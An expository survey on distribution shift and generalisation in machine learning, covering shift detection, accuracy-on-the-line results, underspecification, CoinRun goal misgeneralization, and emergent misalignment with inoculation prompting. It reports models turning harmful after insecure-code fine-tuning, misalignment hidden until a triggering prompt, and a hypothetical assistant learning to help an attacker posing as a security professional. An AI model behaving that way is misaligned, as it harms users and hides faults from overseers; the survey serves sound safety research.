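| Distribution of inputs | Fixed, or changes in ways the developer can follow | May change unpredictably | An agent gets better at a task and reaches situations it had never met earlier in training |

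The definition of distribution shift uses only the last row, but the word "deployment" tends to imply the other three as well. In the last exception, the agent meets new conditions though no one has deployed it. Conversely, when an agent trains inside a company's real workflow, its mistakes can already affect customers, yet its inputs may be very close to those it will meet after training.

So far, training and deployment have mostly been separate stages. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers of today's large language models train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. The model learns nothing from its users until the developer trains a new version. Each version's training therefore has a definite end, even if the distribution before that date is hard to describe.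 But data from one version's deployment can be used to train the next. Wan and colleagues note that developers have trained on data from their own users, and for their index they ask companies to name the products that supply it.

There would be no such date with *continual learning*, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it. The Oxford group expects commercial pressure towards continual learning, but says it is not yet used at scale in the most advanced models and may be some way off. Feng also describes learning from all interactions as a goal that developers cannot yet achieve.

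The Oxford group imagines a coding assistant that learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Sometimes the assistant refuses a request that sounds like an attempt to break into a computer system, and the user objects that she is a security professional. Most users who object are telling the truth, so the assistant gradually learns to give way. Suppose that after six months it helps a real attacker who makes the same objection. The failure looks like a mismatch when judged against the data from before the assistant's release, where the attacker's request may be unusual. But the request is ordinary in the data the assistant has learned from since then, so by that standard it is doing what it was trained to do.

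The unit has changed as well as the reference environment, because six months of updates have replaced the assistant that evaluators tested before release. An engineer could still apply Bourrat and Griffiths's schema by saving a copy of the weights and treating all the data up to then as that copy's training data. She would have to repeat this for every day on which a failure occurred.

The Oxford group lists some possible responses, none fully developed. One is to require developers to log what a model learns in use, which would supply the record this engineer needs. Another is to set a measurable limit on how far a model can move from the version evaluators tested, and to require a new evaluation if it passes that limit. This check compares two versions of a model, so a regulator could carry it out without knowing the training distribution of either.

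## Whether distance from the training data predicts failure

An engineer who cannot specify a training distribution exactly may still be able to tell when new inputs differ from the training data. If that difference predicts errors, a rough description of the training distribution would be good enough for many purposes. But predicting the average error over many cases requires different evidence from predicting the outcome of a single case.

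The imaginary classifier from the night-picture example mislabels 10% of day pictures and 40% of night pictures. If 600 of 1,000 new pictures were taken at night, an engineer can expect 280 errors. The actual number will usually fall between 254 and 306, so her forecast of the overall error rate will usually be within three percentage points. Suppose she also flags every night picture as unusual and sends it to a biologist. The biologist will find about 240 errors, but the other 360 or so flags (60%) will be false alarms, and the biologist won't see the 40 or so errors among the day pictures.

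### How engineers measure distance

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The analyst picks a statistic, such as the share of older patients, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. At the first hospital, 20% of patients are older, and the model errs on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. Suppose 21.5% of patients in a later sample are older. With 10,000 patients in each sample, chance would produce this difference less than 1% of the time, so the test detects the shift, even though it adds only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. If each sample had 50 patients, the test would more often than not miss a rise from 20% to 35%, which increases the error rate by ten times as much. The test result is a poor measure of harm because it depends on the sample size as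 well as the shift.

The accuracy of the classifier that estimates importance weights also measures the distance between the training and deployment data. Accuracy no better than chance means the classifier cannot distinguish training records from deployment records, and higher accuracy means the two sets are further apart. Given only the patients' age groups, the best possible classifier identifies the correct hospital for 75% of patients. Adding record numbers, which differ between the two hospitals, raises its accuracy to 100%, so the distance depends on which features the analyst includes.

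For images and text, analysts often measure distance inside the model. A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, its *internal representation*, before it produces an answer. *At the Edge of Understanding* proposes a score based on a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds this list from a small number of active features. If h is the internal representation and ĥ the rebuilt version, the score is

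F = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the typical rebuilding error in training, zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate it. An input scores high if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly or needs rare features to do so. A feature that is active in half of the training examples adds nothing, while one that is active in 1% of them adds 4.6 for each unit of activity.

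Analysts can also fit a model of the training distribution and use its *likelihood*, the probability it gives to a new input, to judge whether that input is out-of-distribution. But an input can have a high likelihood and still be unlike the training data. Suppose each training record lists 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A record of 100 heads is about 11 million times as likely as any particular record with 60 heads, yet almost every record in the training data has around 60 heads and none has 100. A detector that flags only unlikely records would miss the record of 100 heads.

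None of these measures is standard. Tamang and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how best to detect shifts in data with many dimensions, such as most images and text.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the error rate

All of these distances use inputs without their correct answers, because engineers usually lack the answers for deployment. This limits what any of them can predict. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 new pictures as either coyote or bobcat:

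- If every label is right, its error rate is 0%.
- If every label is wrong, its error rate is 100%.

The pictures, the classifier's answers and every distance from the training data are the same in both cases, but the error differs. Both cases are extreme, but they are enough to refute the equally extreme claim that unlabelled data alone determine the error.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) proved the stronger result that, in general, identifying a model's accuracy in deployment is as hard as identifying the best possible model for deployment. As a simple case, if an analyst had a method that gave the accuracy of any classifier from unlabelled pictures, she could change the classifier's answer for one small group of pictures and apply the method again. If the accuracy rose, the new answer would be better for that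 group. By repeating this for every group, she would find the best classifier without seeing a correct label. Garg and colleagues conclude that every method for predicting accuracy rests on assumptions about the shift, whether or not its designers state them.

Their own method, Average Thresholded Confidence, makes such an assumption. Most classifiers give a confidence score with each answer. The engineer chooses a threshold so that the share of held-out training cases scoring above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the hospital's model is right for 92% of held-out patients, and 92% of its answers for them score above 0.7, she sets the threshold at 0.7. If only 85% of its answers at the second hospital score above 0.7, she predicts an accuracy of 85% there. In tests on several image collections, including corrupted photographs and reproductions of existing datasets, the method's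 estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

This is good evidence that confidence often falls along with accuracy. But the method would fail for the borderline patients on whom the two hospitals disagree, because the model's confidence would be the same at both.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

A developer can also try to predict a model's accuracy after a distribution shift from its accuracy before the shift. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on shifted data, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

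They converted each accuracy to a *probit* scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. For many shifts, the models then lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories | A repeat of its collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
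| ImageNet | The new images of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images up to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 onwards | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, for models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, for models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models lost accuracy by a predictable amount, so the line differed from the one on which both accuracies are equal. When Miller and colleagues changed the size of a CIFAR-10 model, trained it for longer or gave it only 1% of the training data, its accuracies moved along the same line.

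They also offered a simple theory of why lines appear. Two classes of data form two round clouds. The shift moves the centres of the clouds closer together, changes how widely they spread, and adds a push in a random direction. If α is the factor by which the distance between the centres changes and γ the factor for the spread, then for straight-line classifiers

probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(original accuracy).

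The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows, because a random push then almost never lines up with the direction a classifier uses. With α/γ = 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy before the shift would have about 82% after it, and one with 99% would have about 95%. The theory requires the push to be independent of the models. An adversary who knows the models can choose a direction that harms some of them far more than others, so that their accuracies no longer fall on the line.

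Miller and colleagues' results support using the training distribution as a reference more than they support using distance as a predictor. The distance between the old and new images was the same for all the models trained on ImageNet, so it cannot explain why some did better than others. A bound like that of Ben-David and colleagues limits how far accuracy can change but allows any pattern within that limit. The slope of the line relating accuracy on the old images to accuracy on the new ones comes from labelled deployment data, so developers cannot use the line until someone has labelled deployment cases. A developer who has tested a dozen models on such data can use it to predict how the next one will do, which helps in choosing between models.

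Even with labels, the linear trend between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on new data can break down. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for breast cancer in tissue images from hospitals that stain and scan samples differently. Among models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. The trend was also weak when they added one kind of random noise to CIFAR-10 images (R² = 0.44), but strong when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as real images (R² = 0.93). This difference agrees with a version of their theory, but an engineer would be unlikely to guess from the size of the noise which case applied.

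*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows how the relation can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy before the shift have lower accuracy after it. In one experiment, models were trained on images of handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label, then tested on images where the match was weaker. The usual line appeared when the training labels were clean. It disappeared when some labels were wrong and the models fitted them exactly, but stopping training early restored it. This is probably because a model can fit a wrong label only by relying on incidental details of the image, which mislead it on other images. The paper reports the same failure on satellite images, so the neat line for such images in the table depends partly on how developers train their models.

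Miller and colleagues took models trained only on ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on a second test set made by repeating CIFAR-10's collection process. Both test sets differed from the models' training distribution, but the models were still less accurate on the second. Their accuracy fell by less than that of models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from harder pictures and part from the difference from training, even where a line fitted to the two accuracies predicts the total drop almost perfectly.

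### Using measured shift to limit unmeasured shift

Unlabelled data show how inputs have changed but not how the relation between input and outcome has changed. They would still be useful if the two kinds of change tended to be similar in size. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tested this with two projects in which many social-science laboratories ran the same experiments. The projects cover 680 studies from 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses about topics such as moral judgement and the effect of describing a choice as a gain or a loss.

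For each hypothesis, they took every pair of sites and used the result at one site, the source, to try to predict the result at the other, the target. They also used the target's data on people's traits, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, but held back its outcomes to check the prediction.

They first tried the standard remedy of adjusting for the recorded traits. Ranges that should have contained the target's result 95% of the time did so less often, and sometimes less often than ranges that ignored the shift. The adjusted ranges were too narrow because they left out the uncertainty from everything the laboratories had not recorded.

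Jin and colleagues then compared the sizes of the two shifts. Let φ be a number computed for each participant whose average is the effect of the treatment, and let φ_P(x) be its average at the source among people with traits x. The difference between the effects at target Q and source P is

{E_Q[φ_P(x)] − E_P[φ_P(x)]} + E_Q[φ − φ_P(x)].

The first part comes from differences in recorded traits and the second from everything else. The strength of the second part is its size divided by the standard deviation of φ − φ_P(x) at the source. The shift in recorded traits is the root mean square of the differences in each trait's average, with each difference divided by that trait's standard deviation. If two sites differ by 0.3 standard deviations in average age and 0.4 in average education, the shift is √((0.09 + 0.16)/2) ≈ 0.35.

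On these scales, the unmeasured shift was usually smaller than the measured one, and it tended to be larger where the measured shift was larger. Jin and colleagues suggest treating the signed ratio of the unmeasured shift to the measured one as roughly 0.75 times a standard normal variable. Under that rule, the unmeasured shift would be smaller than the measured shift in about 82% of cases, and no more than about 1.5 times the measured shift in 95% of cases. Prediction ranges built on this relationship had the right coverage and were much narrower than ranges that allow for the worst case.

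This can be true even if, as Liu and colleagues found, a changed relation caused most of the large drops in tabular data. When records leave out most of what determines an outcome, a weaker shift in the unrecorded factors can cause most of the drop in performance. Suppose the recorded traits explain 5% of the variance in an outcome whose standard deviation is 1. The explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.22 and the unexplained part 0.97. A measured shift of strength 0.3 changes the average outcome by 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.07, while an unmeasured shift of strength 0.2 changes it by 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.19, nearly three times as much.

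Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, independent accidents make some kinds of people slightly more or less common at a site. These accidents affect recorded and unrecorded traits alike, so the recorded ones give a fair idea of how strong the disturbance was. They warn that the model may not fit if the recruitment strategy changes, for example if a study recruits university students first and only middle-aged people later. The start-up that used students as the healthy group for its blood test made this kind of change.

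When Jin and colleagues measured the two shifts in other ways, the pattern either disappeared or gave much wider ranges. They had theoretical reasons for the measures they chose, and the pattern held in both projects, but a test on new kinds of data would be stronger evidence. Their study is also about the effects of treatments in experiments, so an engineer who applied the rule to a classifier's errors would be assuming that it carries over.

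### Deciding when an agent should ask for help

Predicting a single failure matters most for a system that acts on its own, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the mistake. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested such prediction with the CoinRun agent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that this agent runs to the right-hand wall wherever the coin is. In each experiment, Trinh and colleagues ran the agent on 1,000 levels with the coin in a random place and let it ask for help. When it asked, a second agent trained on such levels chose the next action.

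Trinh and colleagues compared ways for an agent to decide when to ask for help. Five used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, for instance by asking whenever the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold. Two others used Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map training examples close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign that an input is unusual. One measured this distance from the image on the screen and the other from the agent's internal representation. The researchers set the thresholds from levels seen in training and compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

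All seven methods did better than an agent that never asked for help. But an agent that asked at random moments did significantly better than the five methods based on uncertainty, and about as well as the two based on anomalies. The uncertainty-based agent asked mostly when it had reached the wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it passed the coin, even though the coin's position was what differed from training.

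To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies, which only chose when to ask, directly on the levels with moved coins. Both did far better than every other method. The one that received the image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It seems to have learned to ask near ledges instead, where many of the coins were.

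Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation doesn't encode the coin at all. The agent could earn its reward in training by running right, so it didn't need to track the coin. If they are right, no distance within that representation could reflect the coin's having moved. A distance between images could, but the coin covers so few pixels that ordinary variation in backgrounds and monsters changes that distance much more.

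A 2026 follow-up study by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut summarises, changed the rules so that the helper keeps control for the rest of the level. Deep-SVDD and another established detector still did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to request help. Two simple methods did better: requesting help when the agent's preferred action has a low probability, and requesting it at random moments. Both were in the earlier study, which used the second as its random baseline. Late requests are probably more useful under the new rules, because a helper who takes over at the wall can still go back for the coin.

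This success would not carry over to a more dangerous task. Asking at random moments works here because an agent that spends a long time on a level has probably gone wrong, and reaching the wall does not harm it. If reaching the wall had killed the agent, a request made there would have come too late. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

Small changes can accompany total failure in language models as well as in a small game like CoinRun. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model set up to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Two datasets contained the same underlying questions. Reinforcement learning on one dataset raised accuracy there but reduced accuracy on the other to 0%, whichever dataset the researchers trained on. They concluded that training had changed which character the model adopted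 rather than what it could do. They built the model to show this effect, so the result doesn't measure how often it happens by accident. But it shows that a distance based on the content of the questions can be close to zero even when the model fails completely.

Current agents also have trouble knowing when to ask for clarification, for reasons that may have little to do with distance from the training data. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on coding tasks. The models scored between 75% and 89% when the instructions were complete, but between 4% and 24% when they had to notice that something was missing or ambiguous. Vague instructions are common in ordinary work and presumably in training data too, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might not flag them. Elfeki and colleagues report that further reinforcement learning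 can close the gap.

### Misspelt questions and language models

*At the Edge of Understanding* tests whether distance from the training data tracks performance in language models. In a small model trained on TinyStories, the number of active features in the internal representation rose almost linearly as the researchers misspelled more words. With an error in every word, the number was nearly 30% higher than for clean text. In this controlled setting, the number of active features reflected how far the researchers had moved the text from the training data.

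They then put single-character errors into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and gave it to three larger models.

| Model | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy with errors in 5% of words | Growth in the share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 1.5 times |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | 1.6 times |

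Accuracy fell as the share of misspelt words rose, so greater distance from the training data predicted lower average accuracy, but it predicted the size of the drop poorly. GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points when 5% of words contained an error, and only another 6 when the share rose from 5% to 75%. A straight line through the first two results would have predicted a loss of more than 100 points at 75%.

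The three models kept the same ranking, and their error rates grew by similar factors, as one might expect from the linear trends reported by Miller and colleagues. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and all are small or old compared with the leading systems of 2026.

It is also unclear why accuracy fell. For models trained on web text, the experiment mostly changes how familiar the words are, without leaving the support of the training distribution. A misspelt technical term can also make a question harder for people. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell even though its written reasoning mostly suggested that it had noticed the errors in the questions, so detecting unusual input was evidently not enough to prevent mistakes.

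A developer could also use the same distance score to choose training data, even where it is too crude to forecast errors. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model on misspelt stories, examples scoring above the 70th percentile led to a final loss more than 3% lower than examples in the bottom tenth did.

For individual answers, a language model's confidence may predict failure better than distance from the training data does, and measuring it doesn't require access to that data. Plaut and his collaborators tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability a model assigned to its chosen answer tended to be higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong. This held both for models tuned for chat and for those with only pretraining, and the difference was clearer in more capable models.

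The chat models' probabilities nevertheless did not match how often the models were right. Plaut gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. A user can identify every mistake by looking for 0.8. But if the model answers half of the questions correctly, its average confidence is 0.85, which suggests an accuracy of 85% instead of 50%. Particular failures are easier to predict than the average in this example, the reverse of the night pictures. The user could correct the average with a few dozen labelled answers, provided that the model still gave 0.9 to right answers and 0.8 to wrong ones after the next shift.

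## Whether the training distribution settles how a model behaves outside it

Suppose an engineer knows the probability of every input and outcome in the training distribution but has not yet trained a model. She can work out which models would do well on that distribution. If those models all behave alike on other inputs, she can predict how her model will behave there. Otherwise, she needs information besides the distribution to predict this.

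Models that fit the training distribution equally well can behave differently outside it. Suppose a model predicts an outcome y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ both always equal y in training. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 then fits the training data perfectly. If a deployment case has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model predicts w₁, which could be any number. More training data of the same kind would not reduce the range of possible values.

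### Models that differ only in their random seed

This condition is called *underspecification*: many models fit the training distribution equally well but behave differently outside it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish it from the more familiar problem of models relying on a cue that is missing in deployment. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous. If the training pictures include these marks, the models that are most accurate on those pictures must use them, and will all do worse on pictures without marks. With underspecification, by contrast, some of the equally accurate models may work well in deployment, but held-out tests cannot identify them.

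D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. They then tested all 50 copies on ordinary pictures, heavily corrupted versions, and ObjectNet, a set of pictures of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models (points) |
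|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

If accuracy on pixelated pictures follows a bell curve, about 95% of such copies of the model score between 15% and 24.4% on them, although the copies score almost the same on ordinary pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict which copies would do better on corrupted ones.

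The seed explains only a small part of the failure. Accuracy fell by an average of 56 points on pixelated pictures, and someone who had seen earlier copies' results could usually have predicted a new copy's accuracy to within five points. But copies with similar average accuracy can differ more in their answers to individual pictures. On ObjectNet, where the copies scored nearly the same, two copies gave different answers to 51% of the pictures, compared with 24.5% for ordinary pictures of the same categories.

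The differences were also large in a test of BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' scores matched people's about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned professions, some models relied on gender much more than others. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

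### Two goals with the same reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that CoinRun agents behaved the same way across several seeds, generally running past the moved coin to the right-hand wall.

Let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. As *CoinRun* (2023) notes, R = R′ on every training level, because the coin was always at that end. For any policy π (a rule for choosing actions), the average rewards over the training levels are therefore equal as well:

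E[R(π)] = E[R′(π)].

The same is true of any other statistic, such as the variance of the rewards or their correlation with something on the screen, because it is calculated from identical numbers. A person who watched the game would probably guess that the coin was the goal, but she would be relying on what she knows about coins in other games.

The agent contained two networks that learned different things from these levels. The *actor* chooses moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. When the researchers replaced the final wall with one that the agent could pass through, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and other tests showed that a visible coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. But the actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. A single training run had thus produced two rules that weren't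 about the coin, "reach the wall" in the critic and "go right" in the actor.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. An engineer could therefore describe 98% of the training distribution correctly and still leave out the part that changed what the agent pursued.

Even when the training data do distinguish two goals, the agent may learn the wrong one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a game in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn nothing. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After destroying all the monsters, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. In training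 it had received points for apples and never for shields, but an agent that always preferred shields would also have done well in the short episodes. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

### Features that never varied

The coin's position is what Shah and colleagues call a "fixed" feature, one that stays the same throughout training. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant could have learned either to book restaurants or to book whatever she prefers. During the pandemic she prefers video calls, and an assistant that learned to book restaurants might try to talk her out of them.

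Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves many features fixed, such as the absence of a world war. If 20 features with two possible values each stay fixed in training, then training covers only one of their 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Developers can vary the features they think of, as the CoinRun researchers did with the coin, but they have to know which ones matter.

When a feature never varies in the training data, the data alone can't establish whether the model will fail when that feature changes. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, whose values the model had to request. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but for an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" All ten examples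 fit both "ask for each unknown" and "ask at least one question, then answer." The examples were in the prompt rather than in the training data, so this is only an analogy to training, but training data presents the same difficulty.

A possible safeguard is to keep several models that fit the training data and ask a person whenever they disagree. Plaut similarly would have an agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Shah and colleagues warn that requiring every model to agree may make the system too cautious. In CoinRun, though, the system might not be cautious enough. Agents with different seeds all ran right, so a group of them might agree on the wrong goal and never ask for help.

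These examples don't show how often fixed features cause failures, because Shah and colleagues designed many of the examples to produce failures. They call for research on what share of fixed features cause them.

### The same code in a different context

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on answers containing insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code themselves, but some also gave toxic or otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

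The answers in the two insecure datasets contained the same kind of code, but the requests gave different reasons for it, and that difference made one of the datasets harmful. A full description of the training distribution would include the reasons, while a description of the content alone, such as "insecure code", would fit both datasets.

Two research groups developed this observation into a technique called *inoculation prompting*. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and unusual tastes in art and music. They added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the start of each training example and removed it for testing. All three datasets produced some emergent misalignment when used without the sentence. Adding it during training greatly reduced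 the misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

A simpler experiment shows that the technique can be selective. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

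Their explanation is that training on an answer changes a model less if the prompt has already made that answer likely. With the usual loss for language models, the gradient that raises the training answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. If a prompt raises p from 1% to 60%, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.40. Training should then do less to change how the model answers without the prompt.

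The effect of a prompt also depends on earlier training. Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals with the prompt "You are Bob." This prompt worked about as well as one that mentioned Spanish directly, but only because of the first stage. Identical fine-tuning data could therefore produce different behaviour in models with different earlier training. A prompt naming a second character, whom the model had learned to associate with capitals, had a weaker effect, which the researchers could not fully explain.

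In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the rest always scored lower. The model was less accurate when tested on reviews with the opposite pattern, but telling it during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy. The training reviews and scores were the same with and without this instruction, so the correlation in the data did not determine how far the model would rely on it.

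Small changes in wording can greatly affect how well a training instruction works. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues wanted to stop a model from learning to agree with users who were wrong. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". They could partly predict which prompts would work: the more strongly a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tends to prevent the model from learning it. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no prompt they tried produced the behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to produce emergent misalignment often fail to do so, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests.

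Later studies have reproduced emergent misalignment but found it sensitive to details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few harmless examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) shows that changing the format of training data without changing its content can also strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment.

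Inoculation may also leave some of the misalignment in place. Tan and colleagues brought it back with a short system prompt, not used in training, about the security of the model's code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that inoculation and mixing harmful data with harmless data can each hide misalignment until a prompt resembles the training context. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that revive the behaviour most strongly are those whose internal representations are closest to that of the inoculation prompt. Here the model behaves worse as inputs get closer to its fine-tuning data, the reverse of what people usually expect from distribution shift.

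### Adding the architecture, the optimiser and the prior

Supporters of the exact view can reply that a distribution never produces a model by itself. Engineers also choose an architecture, an *optimiser* (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a way of setting the starting weights. Together, these choices may determine how the model behaves outside the distribution where the distribution alone does not.

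In the example with two measurements, x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, so ordinary gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step and the difference between them stays fixed. If both weights start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. If they start at 0.6 and 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. An engineer who knows the starting weights can therefore calculate in advance that, for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model will answer 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

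For a large network, the reply is true but less useful. Training is a computer program, so its complete inputs, including every random number, determine its result. But if the engineer can learn that result only by running the program, she can't forecast how the model will behave. She needs a theory of her methods' *inductive bias*, their tendency to favour some of the models that fit the data over others. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that agents tend to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or give more frequent feedback. This fits CoinRun, but an engineer can't use it to predict which goal will be simpler for a network to learn.

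Experiments on emergent misalignment give the reply some support. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) varied the learning schedule of a model trained on risky financial advice. The schedule had little effect on how misaligned the model became, which depended mainly on how closely it had fitted the training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks and varied the share of pretraining examples that showed the unwanted behaviour, from 32.5% to 100%. All the models then had the same alignment training, followed by a few steps of training on the unwanted behaviour in a single task. When that task was easy, the behaviour appeared in 15% to 18% of cases in other domains, whatever the pretraining share. When it was hard, the behaviour spread more widely in models with a higher pretraining share. These regularities are useful, but the researchers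 found them by training the models.

The most developed attempts at a general theory treat training as Bayesian learning. The learner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible settings of the weights, and shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well. *Singular learning theory* applies this idea to neural networks. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theory's predictions in the limit where the data distribution, architecture and loss stay fixed while the amount of data grows without bound. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* denies that the theory explains generalisation at all. The standard form of singular learning theory assumes i.i.d. data, so it provides little information about distribution shift.

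In September 2025, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq tried to remove that assumption in *From SLT to AIT*. He measures error in bits: an outcome to which the learner gave probability p costs log₂(1/p). He then compares the learner with any one network that predicts the data well, which we can call the reference network. Over n cases, his result is

learner's total error ≤ reference network's total error + nε + log₂(V/V_ε).

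Here V is the volume of all the weight settings in a uniform prior, and V_ε is the volume of those whose predictions match the reference network's to within ε bits on every possible input. The learner's probability for the data is an average over the whole prior. The matching settings make up a share V_ε/V of the prior, and each gives the data at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that the reference network gives. The average is therefore at least V_ε/V times 2^(−nε) times the reference network's probability, and taking logarithms gives the bound. The proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so the bound still holds if their source changes.

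A simplified version of CoinRun shows what the bound does and does not guarantee. The learner predicts where the reward is. Settings that predict "at the coin" make up 1% of the prior, and settings that predict "at the wall" make up the other 99%. Both predict perfectly in training, so the proportions stay the same. When the coin first moves, the learner gives the right answer a probability of 1%, for a loss of log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, which is exactly what the bound allows. If the learner then receives the right answer, it rules out the wall settings and makes no more mistakes.

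But developers usually freeze a model's weights before release. A frozen learner would incur the 6.6 bits on every level where the coin had moved, and the bound would no longer apply, because it holds only for a learner that keeps updating on the right answers. Even for a learner that does update, the bound limits the total error but doesn't specify which mistakes the learner will make or when.

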